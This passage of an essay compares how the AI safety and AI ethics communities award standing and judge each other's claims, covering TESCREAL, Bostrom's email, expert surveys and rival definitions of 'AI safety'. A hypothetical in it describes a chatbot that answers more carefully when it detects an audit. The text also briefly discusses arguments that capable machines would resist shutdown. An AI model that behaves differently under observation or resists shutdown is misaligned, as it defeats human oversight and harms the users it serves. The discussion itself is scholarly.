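The community treats a record of accurate forecasting as separate from expertise. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he wanted reports to present the views of experts and "accurate forecasters" side by side. Few academic fields would present the views of people from outside the subject in this way.

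Forecasts also bring people into AI safety. The president of the Pennsylvania club was shaken by an estimate from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who were sceptical about AI risk. They still gave a 7.6% chance that by 2100 AI would either kill more than half of humanity or make the average person about as unhappy as people in Yemen are today. He described this as a guessing game with a one-in-13 chance that half of everybody dies, omitting the milder outcome, and began to consider a career in AI safety. Students also help to run forecasting. The AI safety student team at Harvard supplied the questions for Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a tournament with no prize money.

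### Research papers and personal trust

Ahmed told Overthink that safety researchers publish work on web forums without peer review and build on each other's posts very quickly. Newcomers pick up the vocabulary from a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads the ethnography as describing a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

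Without journal publications as credentials, applicants need someone to vouch for them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than checking "a random person from the internet". MATS partly solves this problem for people without connections by giving them a mentor who can vouch for them later. A place there has itself become a credential, though no university issues it. Applications grew about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares the programme's admission rate to Harvard's.

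The same people then meet again in different jobs. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has staff from the leading AI companies, 80,000 Hours and two effective altruist funders. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and later joined a US government AI centre. A good reputation easily follows someone from one of these jobs to the next, and presumably a bad one does too.

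### Prize competitions

Prizes offer an unknown person a quicker way to be noticed. *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories* (Jones, 2024) announced £200 for the best technical project from an introductory course and £50 for the runner-up. The money matters less to a beginner than having a prize to show a fellowship or an employer.

Larger contests can lead directly to funded work. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson set aside about $200,000 for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases, and said winners might be offered further funded work. The announcement also went out on a podcast feed for LessWrong posts with at least 30 karma, so votes on the forum affected who heard about the contest.

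EA Forum's *Bounty (closed)* lists members' past offers to pay for contributions such as essays on community building, AI safety materials for the public, and arguments about the future of AI. One entry rewards personal connections, with a $5,000 bonus for referring a managing director to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Organisers choose the questions and the judges, so outsiders usually win by doing work that insiders already wanted.

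### The debate over insularity

The community is formally easier to enter than a university, since anyone can write a post, make a forecast or submit an entry. Existing members judge the value of this work, though, and they notice it more readily when it uses their vocabulary and addresses their concerns. Navaie cites a warning by Williams that conformity of style and deference to status could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas".

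The style of argument keeps some people out. A former Atlas fellow told 34th Street Magazine that three men at the camp challenged her feminist views, and that one of them, an instructor, took her aside during the closing party to argue that biology might explain men's success in logical work. She ended up in tears and has since limited her contact with effective altruists. The president of the Pennsylvania club defends the principle that any idea is open to debate if the speaker offers evidence in good faith. The fellow's account is a single case, but it shows a weakness in that principle, because a debate about whether women reason as well as men is harder on the women present than on the men.

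The sharpest public discussion of the field's distance from academia comes from Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism is partly the community's own. The distance exists partly because academics rejected the field first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Ahmed likewise found that many people joined the community because they wanted somewhere to discuss their worries about AI without stigma.

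Safety researchers also argue that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years don't want to wait that long. Peer review in computer science also has other problems, including overworked reviewers who use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Researchers across machine learning, not just in safety, post preprints first, and most have seen the big papers on social media before the conference starts.

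Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual machine learning venues, and reported three answers: they don't know how to write papers for them, they are too busy and don't want to, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Training or time would fix the first two problems. The third answer is what critics mean by insularity, because the people who give it assume that outsiders have nothing to add.

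As a result, researchers outside the community miss out on citations and invitations when someone reinvents their ideas on a forum. Some specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and then "rediscover" methods that others had already published. In the post *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a writer within effective altruism urges people who want to reform the world's ideas to publish in journals and attend academic conferences. The community's distance from computer science is already shrinking, and Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. This does little to improve relations with AI ethics, where many of the people whose respect a safety researcher would need are lawyers or social scientists.

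### Peer review across disciplines in AI ethics

AI ethics has a more conventional academic career path. A researcher submits a paper to FAccT or AIES, anonymous peers review it, and an accepted paper counts towards a doctorate or a university job. However, the readers come from an unusually wide mix of fields. Acuna and Liang measured the range of fields with entropy, which is zero when everything belongs to one field and rises as the fields become more numerous and more evenly balanced. The ethics conferences scored 1.88 and the computer science conferences 1.38. If these scores use natural logarithms, they correspond to roughly six or seven equally common fields in ethics and four in computer science. Authors therefore benefit from writing papers that can convince both sociologists and programmers.

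### Affected communities and lived experience

Members respect more than publication. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, read 526 papers from the two conferences' first four years. They recorded whether each paper dealt with real applications or people's lived experience, how seriously it took unequal harm, and whether it named the groups who suffer it. They believe work that meets these criteria does the most good, so their scheme both measures the field and sets out what they think it should reward.

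Most papers fell short of this ideal. About half were concrete in this sense, roughly a third named an affected group, and only 9% made unequal harm their main subject. Forty percent mentioned no effect on any person or group. A researcher could build a career at these conferences without meeting anyone harmed by an algorithm. But the share of papers that dealt substantially with unequal harm rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

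Lived experience is knowledge people have because something happened to them, such as being refused a benefit by an automated system. Whether it earns a researcher standing is contentious. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) studied their own experience as computing students, turning 16 hours of conversation recorded over six months into three stories. In one, an undergraduate assignment required them to delete unusual patients from a set of medical records, and they recognised people like themselves among the deletions. In another, set early in graduate school, senior colleagues warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their research area. They finally felt at ease in a reading group at Stanford's education school, where people from several disciplines discussed Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL.

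Their complaint is mostly about computational AI research, but some of it concerns AI ethics. Drawing on earlier scholarship, they write that the field discounts work based on lived experience, often by researchers from minority groups, while other ethics researchers gain legitimacy by using numbers. The three are friends who found each other through a shared frustration, so their account doesn't show how common that frustration is. AIES accepted their paper, so at least some gatekeepers give credit for a careful analysis of one's own life.

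The attendees of colour whom Tafesse et al. interviewed had nearly the opposite complaint, that colleagues assumed they were experts because of their identity. Both complaints can be true, since a conference can invite a Black researcher to speak about race because she is Black, and its reviewers can still mark down a paper in which she draws on her own experience.

### Independence from companies

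Raman and colleagues cite work arguing that companies shape what counts as AI ethics, and that the field can make AI development look respectable without restraining it. People who accept this view have reason to ask what a company-funded researcher has left unsaid, and to see turning down a company salary as a mark of seriousness. Nobody seems to have measured how much independence from companies raises a researcher's standing. Such independence can't be a condition of membership, since Google was the most common affiliation at the ethics conferences between 2018 and 2020.

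### One paper with two possible authors

A paper might report that a chatbot advising tenants on housing benefit gives more careful answers when it detects signs of an audit. Safety researchers would care because the system behaves differently under observation, and ethics researchers would care because tenants get worse advice than auditors do.

Suppose Ana wrote the post. She is 25, has a mathematics degree, completed the MATS fellowship and has a high score on LessWrong. She came 40th in a forecasting contest and now works at an AI company. Safety researchers would easily recognize her standing, since they know her mentor and have probably argued with her online. An ethics researcher would see an unreviewed post by an employee of the industry it examines. This reader would give no weight to the fellowship or the contest and would want to know whether Ana had spoken to any tenants.

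Suppose Ruth wrote the same paper. She is a sociologist who grew up in public housing, has published three papers at FAccT, has spent five years working with a tenants' association, and takes no company money. Ethics researchers would consider her an ideal person to write it. Safety researchers would find no forum posts by her and know nobody who could vouch for her. They might wonder who ran the experiments. They would see her years with the tenants as the reason for her interest in the topic, but few would count those years as a qualification.

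### Why standing converts poorly

Some of this is ignorance. Ruth's colleagues can't tell whether Ana's karma is impressive, and Ana's colleagues may not know how hard it is to get into FAccT. A short explanation would help with that, but it wouldn't make either group trust the people who awarded the honour. For example, a prize from an effective altruist foundation is an endorsement by people whose priorities many ethicists reject.

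Other achievements become liabilities. Ana's job gives her a closer view of advanced models, and Krueger says that researchers without such access often feel their work is less relevant. An ethicist would see the same job as compromising her. Technical skill also loses some of its value. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that governments and universities should turn to experts on AI's social side "equally, if not first". She objects when people assume that technical experts can speak about social effects they have never studied.

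A strong paper at a mainstream machine learning conference is probably the credential most respected across both communities, because both include computer scientists who know how much work it took. That helps people like Krueger, who has a university post and a long history with the safety community, but not Ruth or a gifted forecaster who never went to graduate school. Tajfel and Turner listed moving to a better-regarded group as one response to low standing, but Ruth and the forecaster would both lose most of the standing they have if they moved.

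## Judging claims by who makes them

Members of each community find it hard to judge the other's credentials, but they can easily see who its leading speakers are, what their politics are and where their ideas came from. Critics on both sides treat these facts as reasons to distrust what those speakers claim. They usually start from a fair observation about people and draw a conclusion about AI that the observation can't support.

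### The homogeneity argument

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She began with warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom that machines might overtake human intelligence, a concern that had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" and a distraction from the racism and sexism that developers were already building into their systems. Her title also linked AI's problems to the race and gender of the people in charge of it.

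Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team until Musk bought the company, said in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that she was not surprised that people who fear extinction tend to share a race, a gender and an income level. She argued that they seldom suffer from structural inequality, because they are rich, white or male enough to escape it, and so they worry about whether AI could "set off a nuclear weapon". Bristow and colleagues quote a similar remark, that AI is unlikely to harm elites until it has harmed everyone else.

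These remarks can support a modest conclusion about blind spots:

1. People notice a harm more readily when it happens to them or to people they know.
2. AI safety researchers are mostly affluent white men, whom biased software seldom hurts.
3. So AI safety researchers probably overlook or underrate the harm that biased software does.

The history of AI ethics supports the first premise well. Joy Buolamwini began to study face analysis because the software she was using as a student often failed to detect her dark-skinned face. It worked on her fair-skinned roommate, and on Buolamwini once she put on a white Halloween mask. When she and Gebru tested such systems, they found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. A developer whose face the software always detected would have had little reason to run that test.

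The second premise has weaker support because, although technical safety researchers are overwhelmingly men, the figures on race cover effective altruists in general. A safety researcher could also reply that everyone has blind spots, including people who study present harms and may not look far ahead. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that Bristow and colleagues report. Safety researchers often present their priorities as impartial and in the interest of all humanity, so a group this narrow should expect people to ask whom it has consulted.

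Some critics go further and treat the makeup of the AI safety community as a reason to dismiss its fears:

1. Lesser harms do not reach affluent white men.
2. That is why they fear extinction.
3. So the fear of extinction is unfounded.

This conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. A man with no money worries has more time to read about asteroids, but his wealth doesn't affect whether one will hit the Earth. The second premise is also doubtful. Comfort might explain why a person doesn't worry about discrimination, but not why he worries about extinction. Yann LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen are wealthy white men too, and both dismiss the danger. In American surveys on hazards such as pollution and nuclear power, white men have tended to see less risk than other people, a pattern that psychologists call the white male effect. If the same pattern held for AI, white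 men would be less afraid of a catastrophe than everyone else.

Chowdhury herself was talking about priorities and did not say that a catastrophe is impossible. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, made a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, when he began to warn about superhuman AI. According to Fortune (2023), she called it "a privilege" that he could skip past the discrimination and abuse AI was already spreading. She was also upset that he had held a powerful position at Google for a decade without speaking out, especially after Gebru's disputed departure in 2020. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had stayed silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

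His silence is a reason to doubt that he would stand up for ethics researchers inside a company, but it gives little evidence about how capable machines will become. His ranking of the two problems depends partly on how capable he expects machines to become and partly on how much weight he gives to people who are suffering now. His position in life could well influence that weight.

### The seven movements in TESCREAL

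Gebru and Torres criticize the origins of the ideas. In their TESCREAL paper, published in the journal First Monday, they blame seven related movements for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who came to regard longtermism as dangerous, coined the acronym to avoid repeating seven long names, and described the movements in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

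| Movement | Central idea | Place in the bundle, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to live far longer, think better and gain new senses | The backbone of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s, now mostly defunct |
| Singularitarianism | Technology will develop faster than people can comprehend, perhaps because AI improves itself | Expects this moment to help bring about utopia |
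| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through space | Its manifesto is by Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and form truer beliefs | Grew up around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should do as much good as possible with what they have | Applies rationalist methods to ethics |
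| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important things about an action | Grew out of effective altruism and made safe AGI a priority |

Transhumanism is the link to eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. The second arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the discrimination of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

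Gebru and Torres have some evidence of a connection to eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also see old attitudes in the present movements, such as a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres cites a former effective altruist who told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

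The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanism came out of twentieth-century eugenics.
2. The other movements came out of transhumanism or share many of its members, and discriminatory attitudes persist in them.
3. These movements drive both the race to build AGI and the effort to make it safe.
4. So AGI development and AI safety continue a eugenic tradition, and we should distrust them.

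*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, accuses companies of using words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. But Gebru and Torres's paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics and that a safety researcher could accept. They argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers need to know what a system is for. They therefore recommend building AI for well-defined tasks.

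### Bostrom's email

Torres's best-known evidence is an email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student. It contained a racial slur and the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres came across it in 2022 and centred an article on it, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which Truthdig published in January 2023. Bostrom apologised and said he repudiated the email. Torres objects that Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about race and intelligence.

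The email is relevant to Bostrom's reputation and suggests what one member of an early transhumanist forum felt free to write there. The belief it expresses would count against AI safety research only if it played some part in that research. Bostrom's central argument in *Superintelligence* is that a very capable machine with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. That argument does not depend on differences between groups of people.

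A passage Torres quotes from Bostrom's academic work is more useful evidence than the email. In it, Bostrom lists as an existential risk the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, so that humanity evolves into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Earlier eugenicists had the same worry. Because the passage appears in writing that helped define existential risk, it supports the claim that eugenic ideas influenced the field's early literature. Critics can fairly ask longtermists whether they still share this worry.

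### Replies to the TESCREAL argument

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay by Brennan that is sympathetic to effective altruism, is the most detailed reply. Brennan grants that the concept helps explain to outsiders what opposing camps share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that our descendants could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who quarrel constantly but agree that voters should choose their leaders. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used the term this way in *Prospect* to explain the fears and hopes behind Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI in 2023.

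However, people in the same conversation don't necessarily hold the same beliefs. Brennan's main criticism is that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or colonise space. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, similarly warns that sceptics of the term, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

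Torres's definitions of "TESCREAList" make it easy to judge claims by who makes them. Early in the Truthdig article, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition covers far more people, because effective altruism and longtermism overlap so much and because a person can have links to a movement without believing in it. In May 2023 Gebru went further. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited Bostrom. According to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. By that standard, almost any researcher who discusses the main literature on AI risk would count as part of the movement.

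Gebru and Torres say that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views. Their claim is about what drives the race as a whole, so an engineer who doesn't share them doesn't refute it. But if someone can work on AGI or its risks without sharing the ideology, its history is no reason to reject that person's results.

A movement with an ugly past can still be right. Galton pioneered the study of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, gave it the form that statisticians still use. Researchers who look for racial bias in software routinely use it, and nobody thinks this makes their findings eugenic. The origins of an idea matter more when tradition is the only reason to believe it, or when an old assumption survives in current work. If the former member's account is accurate, the scoring system that deducted points for a low IQ is an example of such an assumption.

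Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will put AI ahead of climate change, and someone who doesn't will probably do the opposite. But they also disagree about values, which better forecasts won't resolve. Torres objects to the idea that the non-birth of trillions of future people would be a worse tragedy than eight billion deaths. Brennan's point does fit the policies people support, which are hard to predict from their intellectual ancestry. Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so does Yudkowsky, whom Torres places at the centre of the bundle. Andreessen, who belongs to the same bundle, wants the reverse.

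Torres replies, as Häggström reports it, that safety researchers who now call for a slowdown will join the accelerationists as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström admits that some facts support this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction and then kept racing, and safety researchers used to avoid talking about a slowdown because they didn't want to look like Luddites. But Torres's claim is a prediction about how people will behave, so it needs evidence about their commitments today more than evidence about Huxley.

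### The Hinton quotation

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of maliciously cutting the last 14 words from a sentence by Hinton that they quote in the TESCREAL paper. The sentence comes from the Rolling Stone article. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over, and the magazine asked whether he stood by this.

Hinton answered that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. In Rolling Stone India, his sentence continues, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently." That ending is 14 words long, so Häggström is right about what Hinton said. The claim that Gebru and Torres left those words out rests on Häggström's account of their paper.

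If they did, the cut matters because the missing words contradict the impression that Hinton dismisses discrimination. It doesn't reverse his meaning, since he ranks the threat from superhuman AI higher in either version. A shortened quotation doesn't prove malice either. Writers often cut a sentence after the part that interests them, and people who already believe an opponent doesn't care about discrimination may see the rest as a polite formality. The Rolling Stone journalist printed the full sentence and still described Hinton as more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality".

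### Explaining away the sceptics

Some people in AI safety do the same thing in the other direction, and explain ethics researchers' scepticism by their politics or feelings:

1. Ethics researchers rarely give good arguments against existential risk.
2. People who hold a view without good arguments must have some other reason for holding it.
3. Identity politics, status-seeking or resentment would supply such a reason.
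4. So their scepticism tells us nothing about how large the risk is.

Häggström gives the most careful version, and sets out the case for existential risk before he speculates about anyone's psychology. His first explanation is the habit of mocking science fiction. It may have begun as a way to sound sensible, but people who repeat it enough may come to believe the whole subject is silly. He mentions the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Margaret), who dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023.

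His second explanation, a political one, is that a disaster that kills everyone doesn't fit a view of harm as conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, so people who hold that view may accept weak evidence that it won't happen. He also cites a report by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that a small share of AI professionals think the world would be fairer if everybody died from AI. Critch relied on his memory of conversations and described AI professionals in general, so his report isn't evidence about ethics researchers in particular.

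In his third explanation, Häggström blames his own side for relying on longtermist arguments in public, which may have led ethics researchers to think the danger isn't urgent.

Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI safety have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as arguments about status, or as politically one-sided "pet issues". Both charges have the same weakness as the homogeneity argument. Nearly everyone who works in a public field cares about status and has political views, so these motives can't explain why one group believes in existential risk and another doesn't.

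Resentment may be real and justified in some cases. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people who raised concerns about algorithmic harm suffered professionally for it, often at companies that now invest in AI safety or at least claim to value it. Some in AI safety have also gloated about the media attention their ideas receive. Someone embittered by these experiences can still be right that a forecast lacks evidence.

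The best reply to the argument is that its first premise is too strong. Häggström's example of a weak response is his own debate with Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher, and a participant is a poor judge of who won. Bristow and colleagues list several serious objections from the ethics side. According to these objections, safety advocates don't explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, attach probabilities to scenarios without evidence, and draw faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons. Safety researchers may have good answers to some or all of these, but a reader can judge that only by looking at the answers, not at the objectors' political views.

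### What surveys can test

If affluent white men feared extinction because they were comfortable, then gender, race and income should predict concern about AI catastrophe. The most relevant survey of experts is Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He collected no personal information, so the survey can't show whether answers differed by gender, race or region.

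Only a small minority of the survey's respondents were safety researchers, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is some indirect evidence against the idea, suggested by both the homogeneity argument and the TESCREAL argument, that fear of AI belongs to a small and peculiar group. However, people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

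A much larger AI Impacts survey of NeurIPS authors, which Field also cites, found that roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Acuna and Liang's estimates for leading computer science conferences imply that about 29% of authors there were white men, assuming race and gender were unrelated. If the survey's respondents resembled those authors, at least a quarter of the worried ones were women or people of colour, even if every white man was worried. The estimates are inferred from names and cover earlier years, and white men may have been more likely to respond. The calculation also can't show whether white men worry more or less than others, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only white men take the danger seriously.

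Professional community was a much better predictor in Field's survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The safety researchers' average probably comes from only seven people, since every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the survey. People who work on a danger would also be expected to take it seriously.

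Field suggests instead that many experts are sceptical because they haven't read the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

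The link was clearer for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But reading may not have changed their minds, since people worried about AI are more likely to look for work on how to control it.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't discuss extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. One short passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them. Sceptics aren't the only ones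 who lack knowledge, since the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

The survey also counts against using identity politics as a general explanation for scepticism. Most respondents were machine learning academics, and 43% of all respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Some written comments raised technical objections, such as the claims that current methods will never lead to general intelligence and that trends in a graph don't predict the future. Other respondents sounded more like ethics researchers. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another was more worried about slow damage to society than about rogue machines. Field didn't ask about politics, so we can't say whether the people who made these comments lean left.

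A proper test would survey AI researchers on their gender, race, income, region and politics, and on their views of both extinction and discrimination. If the claim about blind spots is right, affluent white men will be less concerned than others about discrimination. If comfort produces fear of extinction, they will also be more concerned than others about extinction. The first claim could easily be true and the second false.

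### When facts about a speaker are relevant

Such facts matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Nobody can recalculate either number from agreed premises, so it makes sense to ask what each man knows, how his past predictions turned out and what he stands to gain. Race and gender are much worse guides to accuracy than a record of past predictions. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but the claim may still be true.

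First-hand experience is also evidence. Rolling Stone India describes an older Black woman, under the pseudonym Mellow, who sought housing through a Los Angeles system that scores homeless people on "vulnerability". The system repeatedly marked her as ineligible, and she got a review only after cornering a city official at a public event. She knows things about the system that its designers may not, but she knows them because she used it. Another Black woman of her age who had never applied for housing would not know them. The attendees of colour who told Tafesse and colleagues that people mistook their identity for expertise were complaining that others failed to distinguish identity from experience.

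A group's makeup is relevant when the group makes decisions for others. If a dozen people are choosing which values an AI system should follow, or how to divide a budget between research on extinction and research on discrimination, it matters whether they all come from the same few universities, because there is no single correct answer and the people they leave out may want something different.

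But when others can check an argument or a measurement, they can judge it without considering who presented it. This applies to Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates and to Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would try to avoid shutdown. Either would be just as sound or flawed if someone from the other community had produced it. Anyone who wants to reject one has to find a mistake in the data or the reasoning.

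## Competition for attention, money and the right to define responsible AI

Both communities want ministers to consult them, foundations to fund them and the public to share their worries. Whether one community's gain is the other's loss depends on what they are competing for. A summit has a limited number of seats, and a senator's office may have room for only one adviser on AI, but the public can worry about both biased software and AI escaping human control.

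### Rival definitions of AI safety

The name "AI safety" is worth fighting over because governments have attached it to summits, institutes and budgets. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions of the term in *What Is AI Safety?* They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts.

The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in many of the field's self-descriptions, including the AI Alignment Forum's statement of purpose. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which works out how a system could fail, estimates how likely each failure is and tries to prevent it. This definition can cover social harms, but it excludes work that doesn't use engineering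 methods, such as Bostrom's argument that a capable machine would resist shutdown or a proposal to license very large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, research on bias, privacy and misinformation counts as AI safety as much as research on extinction does.

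Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, had already called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford that brought together researchers from both communities under the sociotechnical label (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

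| Definition of AI safety | What it admits | What it excludes or plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Conception | Loss of control, AI-assisted terrorism, other large disasters | Bias, privacy, economic harm |
| Engineering Conception | Hazard analysis and stress tests, for social harms too | Theoretical arguments about machines' goals, many policy proposals |
| Sociotechnical approach of Lazar and Nelson | Present and future dangers, studied in their social setting | Technical fixes offered as a complete answer |
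| Safety Conception of Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Any work meant to reduce harm from AI, from bias to extinction | Questions of legitimacy and justice that aren't about reducing harm |

One argument for the broad definition is that the same technical problem often causes both kinds of harm. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object that the Catastrophic Conception allows a kind of gatekeeping. Two papers could report similar experiments on today's models, and only the one that mentions future superhuman systems would count as safety research. People who already share the community's outlook are the most likely to mention them. A narrow definition also makes it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting rules on the harm their products do now.

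Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study either kind of harm to publish in the same venues. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include ethics researchers, but it would not settle how to divide the budget. They want to rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, which is what the two communities disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% expects about 400 million deaths on average, and would give most of the money to preventing extinction under any of these definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank highest.

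The broad definition also leaves out part of what AI ethics is about. Suppose a benefits office adopts software that makes fewer mistakes than its staff did and treats every group alike. Claimants might still object that nobody consulted them, or that a private company now decides who gets help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. An ethics researcher could reasonably see their proposal as merging the two fields under the name of AI safety.

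Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, also objected to widening the term "AI safety". He told Semafor for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that the "purposeful confusion of terms here is totally absurd". He contrasted the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator draws enough women in headscarves when someone asks for a car mechanic. The two clearly differ in scale, but one field can include both without treating them as equal. Solana also chose an example that is easy to mock, and his contrast would have been less comic if he had used a person wrongly refused housing by software.

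American policymakers have used "safety" to cover both discrimination and catastrophic harm. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 blueprint, which counts discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a Californian bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring program that rejects women could meet the bill's standard of safety but not the blueprint's. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together because each can interpret it in its own way. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the word this way, covering civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. The vagueness helped both communities, since a precise definition would have forced the drafters to choose between their concerns. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

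### The summit at Bletchley Park

In 2023 the British government chose to give priority to the AI safety community's concerns. It put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models and invited governments, companies and researchers to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together.

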